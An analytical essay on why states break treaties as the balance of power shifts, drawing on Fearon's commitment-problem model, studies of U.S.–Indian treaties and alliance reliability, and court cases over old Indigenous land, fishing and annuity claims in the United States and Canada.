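The Sioux case alone can't show how often a treaty protects a nation less as it grows weaker. Economists and political scientists have looked for the same pattern in other agreements between the United States and Indian nations, and in military alliances between states. Much of this work draws on a theory of why a bargain can fail even though both sides would do better if they kept it.

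### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some division of the disputed land that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever fail to agree on one. One reason is that leaders know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and they can gain by bluffing. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot bind itself now to keep it.

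Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, but each side would lose 10 by fighting. At even odds, war is worth 40 to each side, which is half of 100 minus the 10 lost. A promise to split equally gives each side 50, so neither gains by fighting. If one side's chance of winning then rises to 90 per cent, war becomes worth 80 to that side, 30 more than the promise gives it. If it can get more only by fighting, it will keep its promise only if the penalty for breaking it, or its moral reluctance to do so, outweighs that gain of 30.

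| Stronger side's chance of winning | Value of war to the stronger side | Value of war to the weaker side | Stronger side's share in a split that neither would fight to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 60 per cent | 50 | 30 | 50 to 70 |
| 75 per cent | 65 | 15 | 65 to 85 |
| 90 per cent | 80 | 0 | 80 to 100 |

The equal split survives until the stronger side's chance of winning passes 60 per cent, because the cost of war protects a promise against small shifts in power. The last column also shows why a penalty of 30 may be too small. At 90 per cent the weaker side expects to gain nothing from a war, so it would give up everything rather than fight. A stronger side that gets its way by threats then gains 50 by breaking the promise, without a battle to appear in the records.

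A change in the land's value can also upset the bargain. Suppose the odds stay even, but prospectors find gold in one side's half, which is now worth 150, while the other half is still worth 50. War over the whole 200 is worth 90 to the side without the gold, 40 more than its promised share. On the American frontier, the settlers' power and the value of the land to them often rose together, so it is hard to tell which led the government to break a treaty.

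The side that is about to weaken may foresee that the other will break its promise. Suppose the two sides must divide 100 in each of three generations, and a war, which costs each side 10, would settle the division for all remaining generations. The odds of winning are even today but will be 90 to 10 from the next generation on. An equal split throughout would give each side 150, while a war today is worth only 140 to each, so both prefer a promise to split equally. But from the second generation on, the weaker side could expect only 10 from fighting (a tenth of the remaining 200, less the cost), so the stronger side need not leave it more than that. Even if the weakening side received the whole 100 in the first generation, it would end up with 110. It does better to fight now, although both sides would have preferred a promise they could rely on.

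Fearon's own model runs over endless periods, each with a prize worth 1. Write p₁ for the rising side's chance of winning now, p₂ for its chance from the next period on, c for the declining side's cost of war, and δ for how much each period counts compared with the one before. The declining side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

With δ at 0.9, c at 0.1 and an even chance of winning today, a rise to 56 per cent is enough, because the war costs 0.1 once, while the worse terms last for ever.

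This can happen even when neither side is greedy or deceitful and each understands the other perfectly. Fearon gives the example of 1914, when German leaders were readier to risk a war because they feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise that, once stronger, it would not press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was not worth offering. Fearon suggests that a rising side may be able to avoid this problem by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they gained territory and let their rivals gain some too.

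Fearon described several kinds of commitment problem, and the political scientist Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the same mechanism underlies them all. One kind arises when the things being bargained over affect future bargaining power. Powell mentions the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 as an example. Land often has this effect, because a nation that cedes its hunting grounds has less food of its own and negotiates over the next tract from a weaker position.

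Bahar Leventoğlu and Branislav Slantchev object in *The Armed Peace* (2007) that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The three-generation example assumes that a war settles everything. The Sioux fought while still strong, and won, but the United States kept growing and the peace lasted about eight years.

### Treaties and battles on the frontier

The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney applied a similar calculation to the American frontier in *Raid or Trade?* (1994). Settlers and tribes that claimed the same land could negotiate or fight, and their choice depended on what they stood to lose by each. According to a summary on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, after which warfare became the usual way to settle disputes. A New York Times column quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty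 Ratio* puts the change a decade later. According to the column, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years, and battles rose sharply after the Army expanded during the Civil War.

The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* gives two explanations from the paper. First, tribes in the East were mostly farmers whose land claims were clear and respected by other tribes, so a buyer knew whom to pay. Plains tribes followed the buffalo and found it harder to enforce a claim to any one place, which made negotiation harder. Second, the United States acquired a large standing army. Before that, settlers who wanted Indian land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. In the worked example, if somebody else pays the stronger side's cost of fighting, a war at 60 per cent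 odds is worth 60 to that side instead of 50, so it would no longer accept an equal split. A permanent army also had officers whose careers depended on wars. In 1866 General William Sherman complained that he could not see how to find "a decent excuse for an Indian war".

The army is the more convincing explanation. Unclear claims can't explain the loss of the Black Hills, which lay within boundaries the United States had written into a treaty.

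The counts of treaties and battles are also a poor guide to how fairly the government behaved. The Treaty of New Echota counts as one treaty and no battles, despite the deaths in the removal that followed. Some of the later fall in treaties reflects only the change of label in 1871. Neither count measures whether anyone kept a treaty after signing it.

Land prices might be a better measure of the effect of power. In a 1992 thesis at Montana State University, *The elasticity of force*, Scott Wood developed a theory of how force affects negotiated settlements and tested it on treaties with Indian nations. Wood concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains gives a similar account without a model. It says the colonial powers made treaties because they could not defeat the Indians, but after the War of 1812 the growing settler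 population gave the United States the advantage, and land became a buyer's market.

### The wording of 600 agreements

In *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians* (2012), Arthur Spirling, then a political scientist at Harvard, measured how harsh the terms were in almost 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911. The set is much larger than the list of ratified treaties, partly because it continues for forty years after 1871. Spirling converted the agreements into machine-readable text, used software to compare their wording, and found that they could be placed on a single scale from mild to harsh, according to how much land and other resources the tribe had to give up. Historical examples of mild and harsh agreements helped to show which end of the scale was which.

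Spirling found that the reform of 1871 made little difference to the terms, although there was reason to expect a change because members of the House answered to different voters from the president. The terms had already become harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker.

That is before the date either summary of Anderson and McChesney gives for battles overtaking treaties. If both findings are right, the tribes were doing worse in negotiations before the frontier became more violent. We would expect this from the worked example, since a weaker side that knows its odds gives up more without a fight.

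In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), a short summary of the research, Spirling concludes that particular institutions make little difference to a weaker party faced with overwhelming economic and military power. The evidence is narrower than that, because the reform of 1871 replaced one set of American officials with another, and both worked for the stronger side. We can't infer from it what would have happened if a tribe could have sued the government in an independent court in, say, 1876.

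The scale also measures what the parties wrote down, not what they did afterward. The Fort Laramie treaty would score the same whether or not the government had kept it. So Spirling's work is strong evidence that power affects the terms of new agreements, but it doesn't show whether power predicts which existing agreements a state will break. The most direct evidence on that comes from alliances.

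### How often allies fight when they said they would

It is easier to judge whether states kept alliances than whether they kept land treaties, because a war shows fairly clearly whether an ally came to help. Two early studies, both from 1980, found that states honoured their alliances in only 27 and 23 per cent of cases, according to Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

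The early studies asked whether states joined their allies in war, but some alliances commit the parties only to consult one another or to stay neutral. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell checked what each state had promised in its treaties, and in what circumstances. They found that alliances were reliable 74.5 per cent of the time between 1816 and the end of the Second World War. Most of the difference from the earlier results came from checking what the treaties promised.

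Leeds then tried to explain the other quarter. Forming an alliance requires sacrifices, so leaders who form one probably mean to keep it. A breach should therefore be most likely where breaking the treaty would do a state little harm or where something has changed since the parties signed. Leeds (2003) tested this in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, using alliances between 1816 and 1944. Changes in a state's power and in the way it made policy were strong predictors of a broken commitment. Major powers and undemocratic states, which Leeds expected to suffer less from breaking their word, did so more often.

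This is the best evidence that shifts in power matter to existing promises, though it doesn't quite match the worked example, in which the side that gains power breaks the promise in order to take more from its partner. An ally whose power has changed may have become too strong to need the alliance or too weak to risk fighting. A change in how a country makes its decisions, such as a coup, has nothing directly to do with the balance of power.

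Later studies found lower rates. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the same approach to 2003, and Storm reports that they found states had fulfilled 50 per cent of their commitments, but only 41 per cent of those in defence pacts. Daina Chiba and colleagues collected new data covering two hundred years for *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* and found that states had fulfilled about two-thirds of their commitments. They too found that states were less reliable after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for much of that fall.

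### Why the rates differ

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data imply that the United States has fulfilled no alliance commitments since 1945. Storm finds this hard to reconcile with the survival of most American alliances, and attributes the result to how the studies choose and score their cases.

An alliance enters the data only when a war tests it, and potential attackers presumably try to avoid countries whose allies would fight. If, to use invented numbers, 80 out of 100 alliances were reliable and attackers tested 5 of these and 15 of the others, only 25 per cent of the tested alliances would be honoured, although 80 per cent of all the alliances were reliable. Wars between states have also been fairly rare since 1945, so a few unusual cases can change the rate a lot.

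The overall rate also depends on the types of promise. A promise to stay neutral is usually easier to keep than a promise to fight. If states kept 57 of 60 neutrality pacts and 16 of 40 defence pacts, the overall rate would be 73 per cent, but the rate for defence pacts would be only 40 per cent. Governments can also make promises easier to keep by writing narrow conditions into them. Easier promises raise the overall rate, while attackers' choice of targets lowers it, and nobody knows by how much in either case.

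Even in a single case, it can be hard to say whether a promise was kept. The treaty behind the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, an alliance that included Pakistan and the United States, obliged the United States to act only against communist aggression. It therefore broke no promise under that treaty by staying out when India attacked Pakistan in 1971. But Storm notes that a separate agreement from 1959 did commit the United States to Pakistan's defence, so the same war can count as a failure to keep that promise without being a test of the alliance treaty. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, American forces supported Taiwan without joining the fighting, which would count as a failure in a study that requires an ally to enter the war. Chiba and colleagues show that the unit matters too, because they calculate reliability both for whole alliances and for individual allies. If six out of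 ten allies come to a country's aid, 60 per cent of the allies kept their word, but whether the alliance did depends on the researcher's rule.

These difficulties make the exact percentages unreliable. Leeds's finding about changes in power is less affected, because it compares alliances scored by the same rules. But a 75 per cent rate for alliances can't be taken as the chance that a state will keep a promise to an indigenous nation. An ally that doubts its partner can look for another, and it usually hasn't given up territory in advance for the alliance. Leaders also tend to choose allies whose wars they might be willing to join. The United States made treaties with Indian nations because it wanted their land, and in exchange for much of that land it made promises that later governments would have to keep.

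The penalty for breaking a promise is probably the hardest part of the example to measure. *Previous commitments & future promises*, a Canadian conference paper, says that few scholars have examined how breaking commitments affects a state's ability to make new ones. A bad reputation should hurt a state when its partners can deal with someone else. Indian nations mostly could not, because from 1790 federal law recognised sales of their land only if made through a treaty with the United States. A nation that had seen the government break promises to a neighbour could refuse to sell, but it could not sell to a more trustworthy buyer.

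## Do old claims still count in court once others have settled on the land?

An Indian nation that could not stop a government from breaking a promise could sometimes sue later, often after towns and farms had covered the land. Some American and Canadian judges enforced the old right, some awarded money instead, and in one well-known case the U.S. Supreme Court refused to revive it.

### Money for the Black Hills

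After Congress took the Black Hills in 1877, the Sioux had no court to go to for 43 years, until Congress passed a special act in 1920 letting them sue. They sued in 1923. The Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the federal government, dismissed the case in 1942, calling the complaint a moral one that the Constitution did not cover. In 1946 Congress created the Indian Claims Commission to hear old tribal grievances. The Sioux lost there in 1954, had the case reopened because their former lawyers had presented it badly, and won a preliminary ruling in 1974. The Supreme Court's judgment came in 1980, 57 years after they first sued and 103 years after the taking.

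The government eventually stopped disputing that it had dealt dishonourably with the Sioux and owed them about $17.5 million. The remaining dispute was over interest, which the 1946 act did not allow but the Fifth Amendment did if the government had taken property without just compensation. In 1975 the Court of Claims ruled that its 1942 dismissal had settled whether there was a taking, even if that dismissal was wrong. Congress passed a law in 1978 requiring the court to reconsider, and the court found a taking.

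The Supreme Court agreed. According to the text on FindLaw, it upheld interest of 5 per cent a year from 1877 on top of the $17.1 million that the hills had been worth. Simple interest at that rate is $855,000 a year, or about $88 million over 103 years, for a total of roughly $105 million. Compound interest would have made the total about $2.6 billion.

Justice William Rehnquist dissented. He thought Congress had in effect ordered a retrial of a case because it disliked the judgment, something only a higher court may do. He also pointed out that nobody had offered new evidence, so only the interpretation of the events of 1877 had changed. He found it "quite unfair" to judge hurried decisions more than a century old by the views of "revisionist" historians or the morals of another era.

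The majority replied that the 1942 court had never weighed the history freely, because it had applied the presumption of good faith from *Lone Wolf*. This answers the complaint about revisionism well, since much of the evidence against the government came from its own papers of the 1870s. Rehnquist's point about Congress is stronger. The Sioux's lawyer admitted that he could not persuade Congress to grant the interest outright, so Congress left the courts to order a payment it had been unwilling to vote for.

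The tribes refused the money because they thought accepting it would make the taking look like a sale. *Black Hills still not for sale* (Nauman, 2025) reports that the Oglala Sioux lawyer Mario Gonzalez stopped the payment to that tribe in 1980, and that the award has stayed in a federal trust fund ever since. PBS's *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion* (2011) gives the fund's value that year. A note in Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* puts the fund above $2 billion, which is plausible, since $1.3 billion growing at 3 per cent a year from 2011 would reach $2 billion in about 2026. But nobody has published the balance. When a CNN reporter requested it in 2025, the Oglala objected that disclosure would weaken the tribes in business negotiations and put pressure on them to distribute the money.

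Refusing the money is costly. PBS put unemployment on the Oglala's Pine Ridge reservation above 80 per cent in 2011, and some Sioux have sued for a share of the fund, arguing that the hills will never be returned. Others still want the land. The Oglala sued for its return in 1980, but federal judges held that Congress had made the claims process the only remedy, and that process could award only money. *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal* (Perez, 2026) reports that all nine tribes in the state voted on 9 June 2026 to develop a bill returning federal land in the hills. The bill would leave private property alone and would not settle claims under the 1868 treaty, according to Buffalo's Fire's *All nine South Dakota tribes back Black Hills land return effort*.

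Waldron's supersession thesis is a weak objection to a proposal of that kind. Visitors, loggers and nearby towns have come to rely on the federal forests, so a transfer would need terms to protect them. But nobody would lose a home, unlike in the usual example of a city built on a stolen valley.

### The Oneida buy back some land

The Oneida had a reservation of about 300,000 acres in central New York. In a 1794 treaty the United States promised that they could keep it, but New York bought most of it from them over the next few decades without the federal approval that the law required. The tribe last held the disputed land in the small city of Sherrill in 1805. In 1997 and 1998 the Oneida bought several parcels of it on the open market and refused to pay city property tax, arguing that they once again governed the land. Sherrill began proceedings to evict them.

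This would be like the island's fishing villagers buying back one quay at the market price and then declining to pay harbour dues.

In *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the tribe by eight votes to one. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg relied on three doctrines: laches, which bars a claim when the claimant's delay has made it unfair to others; acquiescence, which counts long toleration of a situation against the person who now objects; and impossibility, which covers arrangements that nobody can practicably undo. New York and its towns had governed the area for two centuries. In a passage that JURIST's *Oneida Indian tribe sovereignty ruling* (2005) reproduces, she wrote that this history made "the piecemeal shift in governance" inequitable. A ruling for the tribe would have left parcels exempt from local taxes, and perhaps from local zoning,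 scattered through the city.

The reasoning resembles Waldron's supersession thesis, but laches depends on what the claimant did, whereas Waldron's thirsty newcomers have the same need however promptly the owners complained. Ginsburg held the Oneida's delay against them, although they had little chance of a hearing for much of that time. The Supreme Court did not confirm until 1974 that federal courts could hear their land claim. Nor did anyone in Sherrill need the parcels the way Waldron's raiders needed water, since the sellers had sold willingly. The city instead stood to lose tax revenue and uniform rules. The ruling is closer to Waldron's claim that authority to govern can lapse because people come to depend on a different government.

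Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. He thought that only Congress could end a tribe's immunity from local tax, and that the Oneida were merely using it as a defence against a city trying to collect. In 1985 the Court had ruled that the Oneida could sue for damages over a 1795 land purchase, and Stevens had dissented because he thought the claim was far too old. He now found it perverse that two centuries of inaction did not bar the damages claim but did end the immunity.

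*Sherrill* did not rule out damages, but within months a federal appeals court used the ruling to throw out an award of about $248 million to another New York tribe, the Cayuga. About $211 million of that was interest. The same court then dismissed the Oneida's suit for damages. The Oneida Indian Nation petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that the dismissal contradicted both the 1985 and the 2005 rulings. The State of New York defended the dismissal, describing the claim as covering more than 250,000 acres. The Court declined to take the case in 2011.

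On Waldron's account, even if the Oneida's right to the land lapsed at some point, New York would be excused only from paying rent for the years after that. The lapse doesn't explain why the state should pay nothing for the purchases themselves, or for the decades before anyone could say that expectations had settled.

Ginsburg had pointed to another route. By law, the Interior Department can hold land in trust for a tribe after considering the effect on local governments, and trust land is exempt from local property tax. The department took about 13,000 acres into trust for the Oneida in 2014, after the tribe made a wider settlement with the state. So the arrangement that the Court thought disruptive was workable once the governments involved had negotiated it.

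### A reservation nobody had ended

In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), Jimcy McGirt, a prisoner and member of the Seminole Nation, challenged his Oklahoma conviction for sex crimes against a child. He argued that the state had no power to try him, because the crimes happened on land promised to the Creek Nation in the 1830s and federal law reserves serious crimes by Indians on a reservation for federal courts. Congress began dividing the Creeks' common land into individual plots in 1901, and many of these passed to outsiders. After statehood in 1907, Oklahoma prosecuted crimes there as if the reservation no longer existed.

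The Supreme Court ruled for McGirt by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that only Congress can end a reservation, that it must do so clearly, and that no statute had done so. Dividing the land into plots changed who owned it but not the reservation's outer boundary. Gorsuch treated more than a century of state prosecutions as evidence that officials had ignored the law, and he did not think that ignoring it for long enough could change it.

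Chief Justice John Roberts argued in dissent that the majority was looking for a particular form of words. He said that Congress had abolished the Creek courts, cut back the tribal government and prepared the whole territory to become a state, and that everyone at the time understood that the reservation had ended. He warned that the same reasoning would probably apply to four neighbouring nations, whose lands together with the Creeks' covered 19 million acres and had 1.8 million residents, the great majority of them not Indian. He also warned that decades of convictions would be open to challenge.

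Roberts's reading of what people believed in 1907 is hard to dismiss. But his approach lets a government weaken a tribe's institutions for years and then cite their weakness as evidence that Congress meant to end the reservation. Gorsuch answered the concern about disruption by saying that doctrines such as laches could still protect people who had relied on a mistaken view of the law. *McGirt* and *Sherrill* can therefore both apply to the same place. A reservation's boundary may survive while judges refuse to let the tribe use some of the powers that normally go with it.

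After *McGirt*, Oklahoma's highest criminal court recognised the reservations of the Cherokee, Chickasaw, Choctaw and Seminole nations, but in 2021 it held that the ruling would not reopen convictions that were already final. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022) the Supreme Court decided, again by five to four, that states may prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations. Gorsuch, now in the minority, thought the decision broke a promise to the tribes that Congress had never withdrawn. In 2025 the Oklahoma Supreme Court held that a Creek citizen who lived and worked on the reservation owed state income tax, treating *McGirt* as a ruling about criminal law. The outcome fits Meyer and Waligore's idea of partial supersession fairly well, although the courts did not use it.

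### Half of the salmon

The tribes of western Washington gave up most of their land in treaties of 1854 and 1855 but kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" the territory's citizens. Salmon were so plentiful that neither side expected to interfere with the other's fishing. Then canneries, commercial fleets and sport fishing made the fish scarce, and state officials restricted tribal fishing and arrested those who kept fishing.

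In *United States v. Washington* (1974), a federal trial judge, George Boldt, held that the treaty phrase "in common with" meant sharing equally, which entitled the tribes to the chance to catch half of the harvestable fish. Non-Indian fishermen defied the ruling, and the state's supreme court barred the state fisheries department from carrying it out, so Boldt took charge of the fishery. The U.S. Supreme Court largely upheld his ruling in 1979.

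Three justices disagreed. Justice Lewis Powell argued that the treaties promised access to the old fishing places, on equal terms with everyone else, and did not divide the catch. That is probably the more natural reading of the phrase, but it would have let boats at sea take the whole run before any salmon reached the places where the tribes had a right to fish.

Here the scarcity was much like the drought in Waldron's story, but the judges did not ration the fish per head. Tribal members were a very small part of the state's population, so a per-head ration would have given them a very small share, whereas the treaty gave them half. The majority did allow for change. It treated half as a maximum and tied the tribes' share to what they needed for a moderate living, so a tribe's share would shrink if the tribe dwindled to a few members, or gave up fishing because it had found other means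 of support. Greater demand for fish from other people would not by itself reduce the share.

### Cowichan title in Richmond

The Cowichan Tribes of British Columbia had no treaty for the old village site they claimed, beside the Fraser River in what is now Richmond, near Vancouver. Their claim rested on Aboriginal title, a right to land based on having occupied it before the Crown claimed sovereignty. The Crown granted the land to private buyers between 1871 and 1914.

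In August 2025, after a 513-day trial, Justice Barbara Young of the British Columbia Supreme Court found that the Cowichan still had title to part of the area. The ruling covers Crown, city and private land, and she held that the Crown's grants had infringed the title without justification, according to Powless (2026), in *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case*. She declared most of the federal government's and the city's titles there invalid, but suspended that part of the order for eighteen months. The Cowichan had not asked her to cancel any private titles, and she left the province to negotiate with them over how those titles could coexist with Cowichan title.

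Private owners were still worried. The largest, Montrose Properties, has about 120 hectares of industrial land in the area, including distribution centres used by Canadian Tire and Coca-Cola. It asked Young to reopen the trial, arguing that the case directly affected its land and that it should have been included. In June 2026 she refused, calling the attempt an abuse of process. Gupta (2026), in *First Nation chief says landowner waited too long to challenge Cowichan title*, reported a chief's view that the company should have acted sooner. Delay counted against the settled owner this time, though Montrose has some excuse, because in 2017 another judge in the case rejected the federal government's request that private owners receive formal notice.

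The federal government, the province and Richmond have all appealed the judgment, as have the neighbouring Musqueam and Tsawwassen First Nations, which have their own claims in the area. Since Young will not reopen the trial, Montrose now also depends on the higher courts. In October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear a different title case, over about 200 square kilometres of Nootka Island (Powless, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear appeal of First Nation's Nootka Island claim*, 2026). That case concerns how judges should draw the boundary of an area that a nation occupied, so the result could affect title claims elsewhere.

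### What the outcomes turned on

| Case | Start of the wrong | Ruling | Years between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sioux Nation* | 1877 | 1980 | 103 | $17.1 million plus interest |
| *Sherrill* | 1805 | 2005 | 200 | No tax immunity |
| *United States v. Washington* | Gradual, after treaties of 1854–55 | 1974 | About 120 from the treaties | Up to half of the fish |
| *McGirt* | 1907 | 2020 | 113 | Reservation recognised for serious crimes |
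| *Cowichan* | 1871–1914 | 2025 | 111 to 154 | Title declared, under appeal |

The case with the longest delay had the worst result for a tribe, but results in the other four don't follow the length of the delay. That length also depends partly on which dates we choose. The Oneida waited about 190 years if we count to 1997, when they started to buy land, and 165 if we count to 1970, when they first sued over the land in federal court.

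A written promise helped the Sioux a great deal. The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay for taking land that Congress has recognised as a tribe's, as it did in the 1868 treaty, but not for taking land held under Aboriginal title that Congress never recognised. The Cowichan would probably have recovered nothing under that rule. They could win without a treaty because Canada's constitution has protected existing Aboriginal rights since 1982. The Oneida lost even though they had a federal treaty, so a written promise is neither necessary nor sufficient for a claim to succeed.

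The Creeks won because only a clear act of Congress could end their reservation, and Congress had never passed one. The same rule did not help the Sioux, because the act of 1877 plainly ended their rights and left them able to dispute only the compensation. In *Sherrill* the Court ruled against the Oneida without settling whether their reservation still existed. Had the justices first asked whether Congress had clearly ended it, as Gorsuch later did in *McGirt*, the Oneida would have had a much better chance.

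In British Columbia, repeal may soon work in the other direction. In 2025 the province's Court of Appeal held, by two to one, that a provincial act obliged the government to bring its laws into line with the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights. The government of the day appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada. *BC Attorney General Asks Supreme Court of Canada to Hold Off* (Fraser Valley News Network, 2026) reports that the new Conservative government plans to repeal the act and has asked the court to postpone the hearing because repeal would leave little to decide. The attorney general, Caroline Elliott, accepts that repeal would not change the province's constitutional duties. So the legislature can remove a right that rests on its own statute within a year or two of a court victory, but it can't remove the Cowichan's title that way.

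The kind of remedy mattered too. Judges seem most comfortable ordering a national treasury to pay, because the cost is spread over millions of people and no one has to move. They were least comfortable in *Sherrill*, where the tribe wanted power over future taxes and land use in a city whose residents had never voted for it. *McGirt* also shifted power to govern, but homeowners in Tulsa kept their houses and still paid property tax. The burden fell mainly on prosecutors, on federal courts that suddenly had far more cases, and on victims who had to testify again.

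The fishing cases are the clearest exception to any rule that courts protect the people who came later. Boldt's ruling took fish, and in some cases a living, from families who had broken no treaty themselves. It probably helped that they did not own the salmon until they caught them. Someone with a deed to a warehouse in Richmond has a stronger claim to be left alone, so if negotiations over private land fail, the Cowichan judgment will be a harder test of whether old claims can prevail against people who came later.

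None of these courts asked how much of the land or water the newcomers need now, which is the question Waldron's argument requires. The 1979 fishing judgment came closest, but it measured the needs of the tribes, not those of the people who had arrived since. In *Sherrill*, the equivalent question would have been how much tax the city could do without. A judge who asked it might have let the Oneida keep their exemption on a few parcels and limited how many more they could add, a compromise neither side had proposed.

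## What happens when a promise is kept to the letter but loses its value?

A government can pay the same sum for generations while inflation reduces its value. Because it is still paying, it never has to argue that the promise has lapsed. If it seized land or stopped the payment, people could point to a specific act and sometimes sue over it. In Ontario, the Anishinaabe nations north of Lake Huron and Lake Superior still get $4 a person each year for a territory of more than 100,000 square kilometres.

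### A price that was meant to follow the land

In 1845 the colonial government began licensing mines in the region, although it had no treaty with the Anishinaabe. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024) describes what followed. The chiefs objected to the mines, and in November 1849 two of them led about a hundred people to a mining site at Mica Bay in protest. The governor general ordered their arrest but also told the government to make a treaty.

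William Benjamin Robinson, who negotiated for the Crown in September 1850, had little money to offer. Since 1818 the Crown had usually paid about $10 a person each year for land. At that rate, the 2,662 people covered by Robinson's two treaties would have received about £6,650 a year. He agreed to £1,100 a year, or $1.60 to $1.70 each, plus £4,000 in cash. Robinson argued that the land was poor and that few settlers would want it. Chief Shingwaukonse, who led the Lake Huron delegation, asked for $10 three times, and Robinson refused each time.

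Robinson offered a clause that no earlier treaty had contained. If the territory ever produced enough for the government to raise the annuity "without incurring loss", the government would raise it "from time to time". The payment to each individual was not to exceed £1 a year, then about $4, "or such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased to order". But if the population dropped below two-thirds of its 1850 level, the annuity would shrink in proportion.

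The parties had agreed on what should happen if the land became valuable. The Crown raised the annuity to $4 a person in 1875, after years of demands from the chiefs. The chiefs also won arrears for 1850 to 1874, because the land had already been producing enough to justify an increase. The Crown did not start paying the arrears until 1903, and it has never raised the annuity again.

### Four dollars after 150 years

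If prices rose by an average of 2 per cent a year, the rate the Bank of Canada aims for today, people would have needed $78 in 2025 to buy what $4 bought in 1875. At 2.5 per cent, they would have needed $162. Under these assumptions, the $4 now buys what 10 to 21 cents bought then.

Inflation probably accounts for only a small part of the loss. A family with one person drawing $4 in each of those 150 years would have lost about $8,000 in 2025 money at 2 per cent annual inflation, or about $18,000 at 2.5 per cent. The governments have since agreed or decided to pay more than $220,000 for each living beneficiary, mainly because the annuity was supposed to grow with the revenue from the land.

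Ontario asked the trial judge, Patricia Hennessy, to read an inflation adjustment into the treaties. The adjustment would have looked generous beside $4, but it would only have preserved what the money could buy in 1875, without giving any share of what the mines and forests produced afterwards. Hennessy refused because the parties had already written a clause to deal with changes of this kind.

The government also paid very little in total. Based on the population figures given at trial, the two annuities together came to about $174,000 in 2017, or less than $1.75 per square kilometre of the territory.

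### What the Crown still had to do

The judges disagreed about what the £1 limit meant. Hennessy thought it capped only the payment to each individual, while the total owed to the nations as a group could rise without limit and had to reflect a "fair share" of the Crown's net revenue from the land. The Court of Appeal rejected the fair-share requirement, but a majority accepted the rest of this reading. Until recently, Ontario maintained that any increase above $4 was entirely up to the Crown.

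The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously took a position between these in July 2024. It held that there was a single annuity, owed to the "Chiefs and their Tribes". The Crown had to raise it to $4 a person once the land brought in enough money. Above that, the Crown could choose whether to raise it and by how much, but it had to consider an increase from time to time and decide "liberally" and "justly", subject to review by the courts. The justices doubted that a government in financial crisis would have promised an unlimited increase in 1850, and they found no sign that either side had imagined a two-part annuity.

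The Crown paid the $4 every year, but it broke the treaties because it had not considered an increase since 1875. The wording of the treaties included a duty to revisit the sum, so the Robinson case is not purely one of a promise kept to the letter.

The delay did not defeat the claims, although delay had defeated the Oneida's claims in New York. The court held that Ontario's old time limits for lawsuits did not cover treaty claims, which rest on constitutional rights rather than private contracts.

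### Who sets the amount

In 2023 the Lake Huron nations agreed to a $10 billion settlement, which Canada and Ontario split equally. The Lake Superior nations had claimed about $126 billion, roughly two-thirds of Ontario's yearly revenue. The Supreme Court said that "sticker shock" was no reason to pay them less than they were due, since the Crown's neglect had made the amount so large. But it declined to have a judge calculate the damages straight away. The Crown had promised to consider increases, not to pay a particular sum, and setting one meant weighing what it owed the Anishinaabe against the needs of everyone else in Ontario and Canada. The court gave the Crown six months to negotiate a settlement or, failing that, set an amount itself, which judges could then review.

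In the talks, Canada and Ontario together offered $3 billion and the Superior nations asked for about $35.7 billion, according to the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026). The talks failed, and on 27 January 2025 the Crown set the compensation at $3.6 billion.

Hennessy, who reviewed that decision, criticized how the Crown had negotiated. Its representatives often lacked the authority to take a position, and several chiefs felt they had been given only a chance to "blow off steam". For most of the talks, the Crown would not say openly that it was comparing its figure with the Huron settlement. The $3.6 billion came to about $221,000 for each of 16,259 people, while the Huron settlement came to about $228,000 a person on the population ratio the parties generally accepted. Hennessy thought the similarity an "implausible coincidence"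 unless the Crown had treated parity as a ceiling from the start. But she left the amount unchanged in February 2026 because it fell within the range of honourable results.

Her deference follows from the Supreme Court's reading, but it shows how weak a promise to consider is without a formula. The party that owes the money chooses the figure, and a court asks only whether the choice was defensible. If Robinson had promised, say, 5 per cent of the Crown's net revenue from the land, the parties would still have argued about the accounts, but the Crown could not have used its settlement with one group as a guide to what it owed another.

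Netmizaaggamig Nishnaabeg, one of the twelve Superior nations, told its members that its 7.38 per cent share was secure and would earn interest from January 2025. That share is about $266 million. The notice, *Justice Hennessy's Recent Court Decision February 27, 2026* (Jacobs, 2026), also said that lawyers and community leaders would review the ruling. The nation is one of six of the twelve that also claim they never gave up title to their land.

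The Huron settlement covers only the past. When Hennessy gave her decision, the yearly payment was still $4, and she expected the parties to face similar disputes when they negotiated over the future.

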